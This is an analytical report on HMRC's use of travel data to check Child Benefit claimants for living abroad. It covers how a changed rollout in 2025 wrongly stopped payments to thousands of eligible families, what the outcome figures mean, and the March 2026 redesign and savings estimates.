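In May 2025 a workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to two changes, one of which was to move the payroll check from the beginning of an enquiry to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work. When they were not available in time, it brought in temporary staff and judged the check too complicated for them. The minister told Parliament that HMRC removed the check to "streamline the process" (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*). Both accounts may be true, but the staffing one is more useful to other agencies. The pilot had tested the travel data with skilled reviewers using it, so its results did not apply to the data without them.

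The workshop also approved a new form for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), because the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information about people covered by the Withdrawal Agreement. The new form had 73 questions on 14 pages, up from 14 questions on five pages in the pilot. HMRC sent it to these travellers whatever their nationality, without first testing it on anyone. HMRC could not tell the auditors how many people received the form, but believes that most did.

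In a third, unplanned change, the Home Office's data covered absences over the previous five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. This could lead to flags on people who had been back for years, and on parents whose child had not been born when they were away. HMRC found out about the change only after the rollout had started, because the proportion of claimants matched had stayed about the same. An agency can easily miss a change in what its flags mean if it monitors only how many there are.

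HMRC started slowly, opening 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August. By the middle of September it had opened about 2,000, and the earliest had reached their one-month deadline for replies. That was a good time to pause and review the results, but HMRC instead increased the weekly number to 1,400 and then to more than 5,000.

No senior official was responsible for the programme as a whole. HMRC told the auditors that staff had felt empowered to make the workshop's two changes themselves, and an internal audit in December 2025 found that nobody had formally assessed the risks. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its job was to check legality and data protection, and HMRC did not tell it about the changes. The board says it would expect to be told about major changes. *HMRC 'Customer Abroad'* (2025), the public entry in the Digital Economy Act register, describes the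 pilot as "now continued as Business as Usual". The data sharing had continued, but the way claimants were treated had changed.

### What "ineligible" proves

The National Audit Office compared the two stages using every match that HMRC investigated, as of April 2026. Percentages do not always add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
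| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, 59 per cent were either confirmed eligible or removed by the payroll check. Moving that check meant that the people it removed lost their payments before it removed them. The move does not explain the fall from 54 to 38 per cent, because both columns include those people.

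The two rates are hard to compare for other reasons. The rollout used a longer period of travel data and a simpler payroll check that gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. From late October, HMRC also let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. HMRC thinks these calls explain the lower rate, and they may well explain part of it, since some people who had left could have kept their benefit by saying they hadn't. But the longer period probably brought in more people who had since returned, and the published figures cannot separate the two effects.

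A bigger problem with the word "ineligible" is that HMRC applied it to people who did not reply, and ended their benefit. Dunton reports that in January 2026 HMRC had found 1,109 people non-compliant and had deemed about 5,600 more to have left the country because they had not responded. These interim figures suggest that HMRC made most of its findings because people had not replied, although it later found recording errors in its data and raised its count of ineligible claimants, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

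The order in which HMRC closed cases points the same way. Marks gives monthly totals:

| End of month | Cases closed | Found ineligible | Share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 600 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 9,600 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 9,300 | 39% |

Eligible people had a strong reason to answer quickly, and HMRC cleared them first. The flag would have seemed nearly worthless in December, but right about 90 per cent of the time to someone looking only at the cases closed in January and February.

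Failing to reply is stronger evidence of ineligibility here than it would be in a dispute over savings. A family that has moved to Spain is unlikely to open a letter sent to its old address in Leeds, whereas a family still in Leeds will probably notice that the money has stopped. But some people who still live in the UK will not reply either, especially to a 14-page form. If one in five of the 5,600 non-responders still lived in the UK, about 1,100 eligible families would have lost their benefit, and the true ineligible share would be nearer 35 per cent than 39. HMRC could estimate the actual proportion by choosing 200 non-responders at random and looking for other evidence of where they live.

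Some findings of ineligibility have already turned out to be wrong. The number of claimants counted as ineligible fell by about 300 between March and July 2026 as people challenged the decisions. A finding of ineligibility also does not show whether a claimant acted deliberately.

Published counts of the eligible people who lost payments differ too. A National Audit Office summary gives "over 8000", which appears to exclude the 5,327 people the payroll check cleared. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gives 13,700, HMRC's total from early 2026. By July the total had risen to about 14,400.

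### Who stopped the payments?

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end anybody's entitlement. A member of staff suspended each payment manually, following guidance.

In the first rollout, the flag was, for practical purposes, the decision to stop payments. Before a suspension, staff checked whether the claimant had died, had stopped receiving the benefit, was already under enquiry or was a crown servant abroad. These checks removed 5 per cent of matches, but none of them could show that a claimant was living in the UK, so the flag was the only evidence staff had about that. Unless someone took further action, the family remained without the money.

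The role of staff judgement varied more in decisions to end the benefit. When a claimant sent tickets and bank statements, staff had new evidence to interpret and could change the result, but when nobody replied, they had only the original flag and the lack of a reply to their letter to go on.

HMRC said it suspended payments at the outset because it already did so in similar small programmes and because the pilot had found a high proportion of ineligible claims. But the average family receives about £148 every four weeks, so waiting another four weeks would have cost only about £1.4 million in payments to all 9,300 ineligible claimants, or about 2 per cent of what HMRC says the rollout saved. Even if HMRC could have recovered none of that money, the suspensions would have passed the earlier test for holding a payment only if four weeks without Child Benefit did less than about £95 of harm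 to an eligible family.

### Getting the money back

At the end of October, HMRC stopped opening new enquiries and trained its temporary staff to do a simplified payroll check, a version of the step it had considered too complicated for them a few months earlier. By the middle of November, it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It also set up a dedicated telephone team, apologised and gave people four more weeks to reply.

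HMRC had completed 76 per cent of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93 per cent by the end of December. That is quick for a repair on this scale, although about 1,000 eligible families were still waiting in the new year. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but it cannot say how long the average family went without money. It could have worked this out if it had recorded the dates when each payment stopped and restarted.

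People could get compensation if they asked for it and could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of £63 each. They were about one in 280 of the eligible people whose payments it had suspended. HMRC presents the small number of complaints and payouts as a good sign, but people who have just spent weeks proving where they live may not want to start another claim. HMRC also handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, almost one for every enquiry. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, called HMRC's approach "cavalier" (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*).

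### The March 2026 redesign

HMRC relaunched the programme in March 2026 after changing nearly every step.

| Step | First rollout, from August 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel data | Flights | Flights, ferries and the Channel Tunnel |
| Checks before contact | Deaths, ended claims, existing enquiries, crown servants | The same, plus payroll records, international agreements, children born after the absence, families who had opted out of payments, and Northern Ireland residents travelling to Ireland |
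| First letter | Says that payments have stopped and asks for proof | Asks for proof while payments continue |
| Form | 73 questions for travel to Europe, 18 for elsewhere | 15 questions, with the long form sent later only to people the Withdrawal Agreement may cover |
| Proof of residence | Travel tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a doctor's summary | Travel tickets and bank statements, with online upload from April |
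| No reply after a month | Benefit ends | Payments stop, and the claimant has another month before a decision |
| New enquiries | Up to 5,240 a week | 50 a week at first, then 100 from late April |
| Monitoring | Calls, compliance results and money saved | The same, plus a separate team checking every case and follow-up calls to claimants |

The most important change is the new order of steps, so that a travel record can no longer stop a payment by itself. An eligible family that answers the first letter should lose only the time it takes to reply. The extra travel data should also prevent many of the false flags that arose when families returned by ferry or train.

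The payroll check does not cover the self-employed, and parents without a job have no current payroll record to clear them. As the check removes employees from the queue, these groups will probably make up a larger share of the remaining false flags. HMRC is looking at self-assessment tax records and border entry data, but has not yet found another source that reliably shows where people live. The auditors recommended that HMRC analyse how the risk of fraud and error differs between groups of claimants. That analysis would be a good opportunity to compare false flags between groups as well.

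### The auditor's verdict and the results since

The National Audit Office concluded that the travel data gave HMRC an innovative way to tackle a real cause of overpayment, and that the experience should not deter it from trying new methods. It also found that weak governance led to changes that compromised the rollout and stopped payments to more eligible people than necessary. Both conclusions seem fair, because the pilot supported using the data to choose which claimants to question, and most of the later harm came from stopping payments before questioning them.

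By 27 July 2026, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries in the second rollout and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which Marks compares with 39 per cent in the first rollout. But the 39 per cent includes 5,327 people whom the payroll check would now remove before an enquiry, so the comparison makes the redesign look too good. Without them, about 51 per cent of the closed cases in the first rollout were ineligible. The redesign therefore spares many eligible people an enquiry, but HMRC is not yet finding problems more often in the enquiries it opens. The rate could still rise, because cases in which nobody replies take longest to close.

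HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. That is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or more than three years of average payments, so the estimate depends heavily on how long HMRC assumes it would otherwise have kept paying. HMRC originally forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. That return also includes some smaller compliance projects, and HMRC has not yet worked out the cost of correcting the first rollout.

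HMRC planned to update its estimates for *Budget 2026* (2026), which the Chancellor presented on 28 October. In September, Marks expected the savings to be lower than the roughly £350 million announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to search a longer period of travel records, much as it did by accident in 2025. It intends to exclude absences that ended before the family claimed Child Benefit, and to avoid investigating people again over the same risk. These precautions are sensible, but a longer period would again change what the flag means. HMRC should therefore test the longer period on a random sample, without stopping payments, before using it on the whole caseload.
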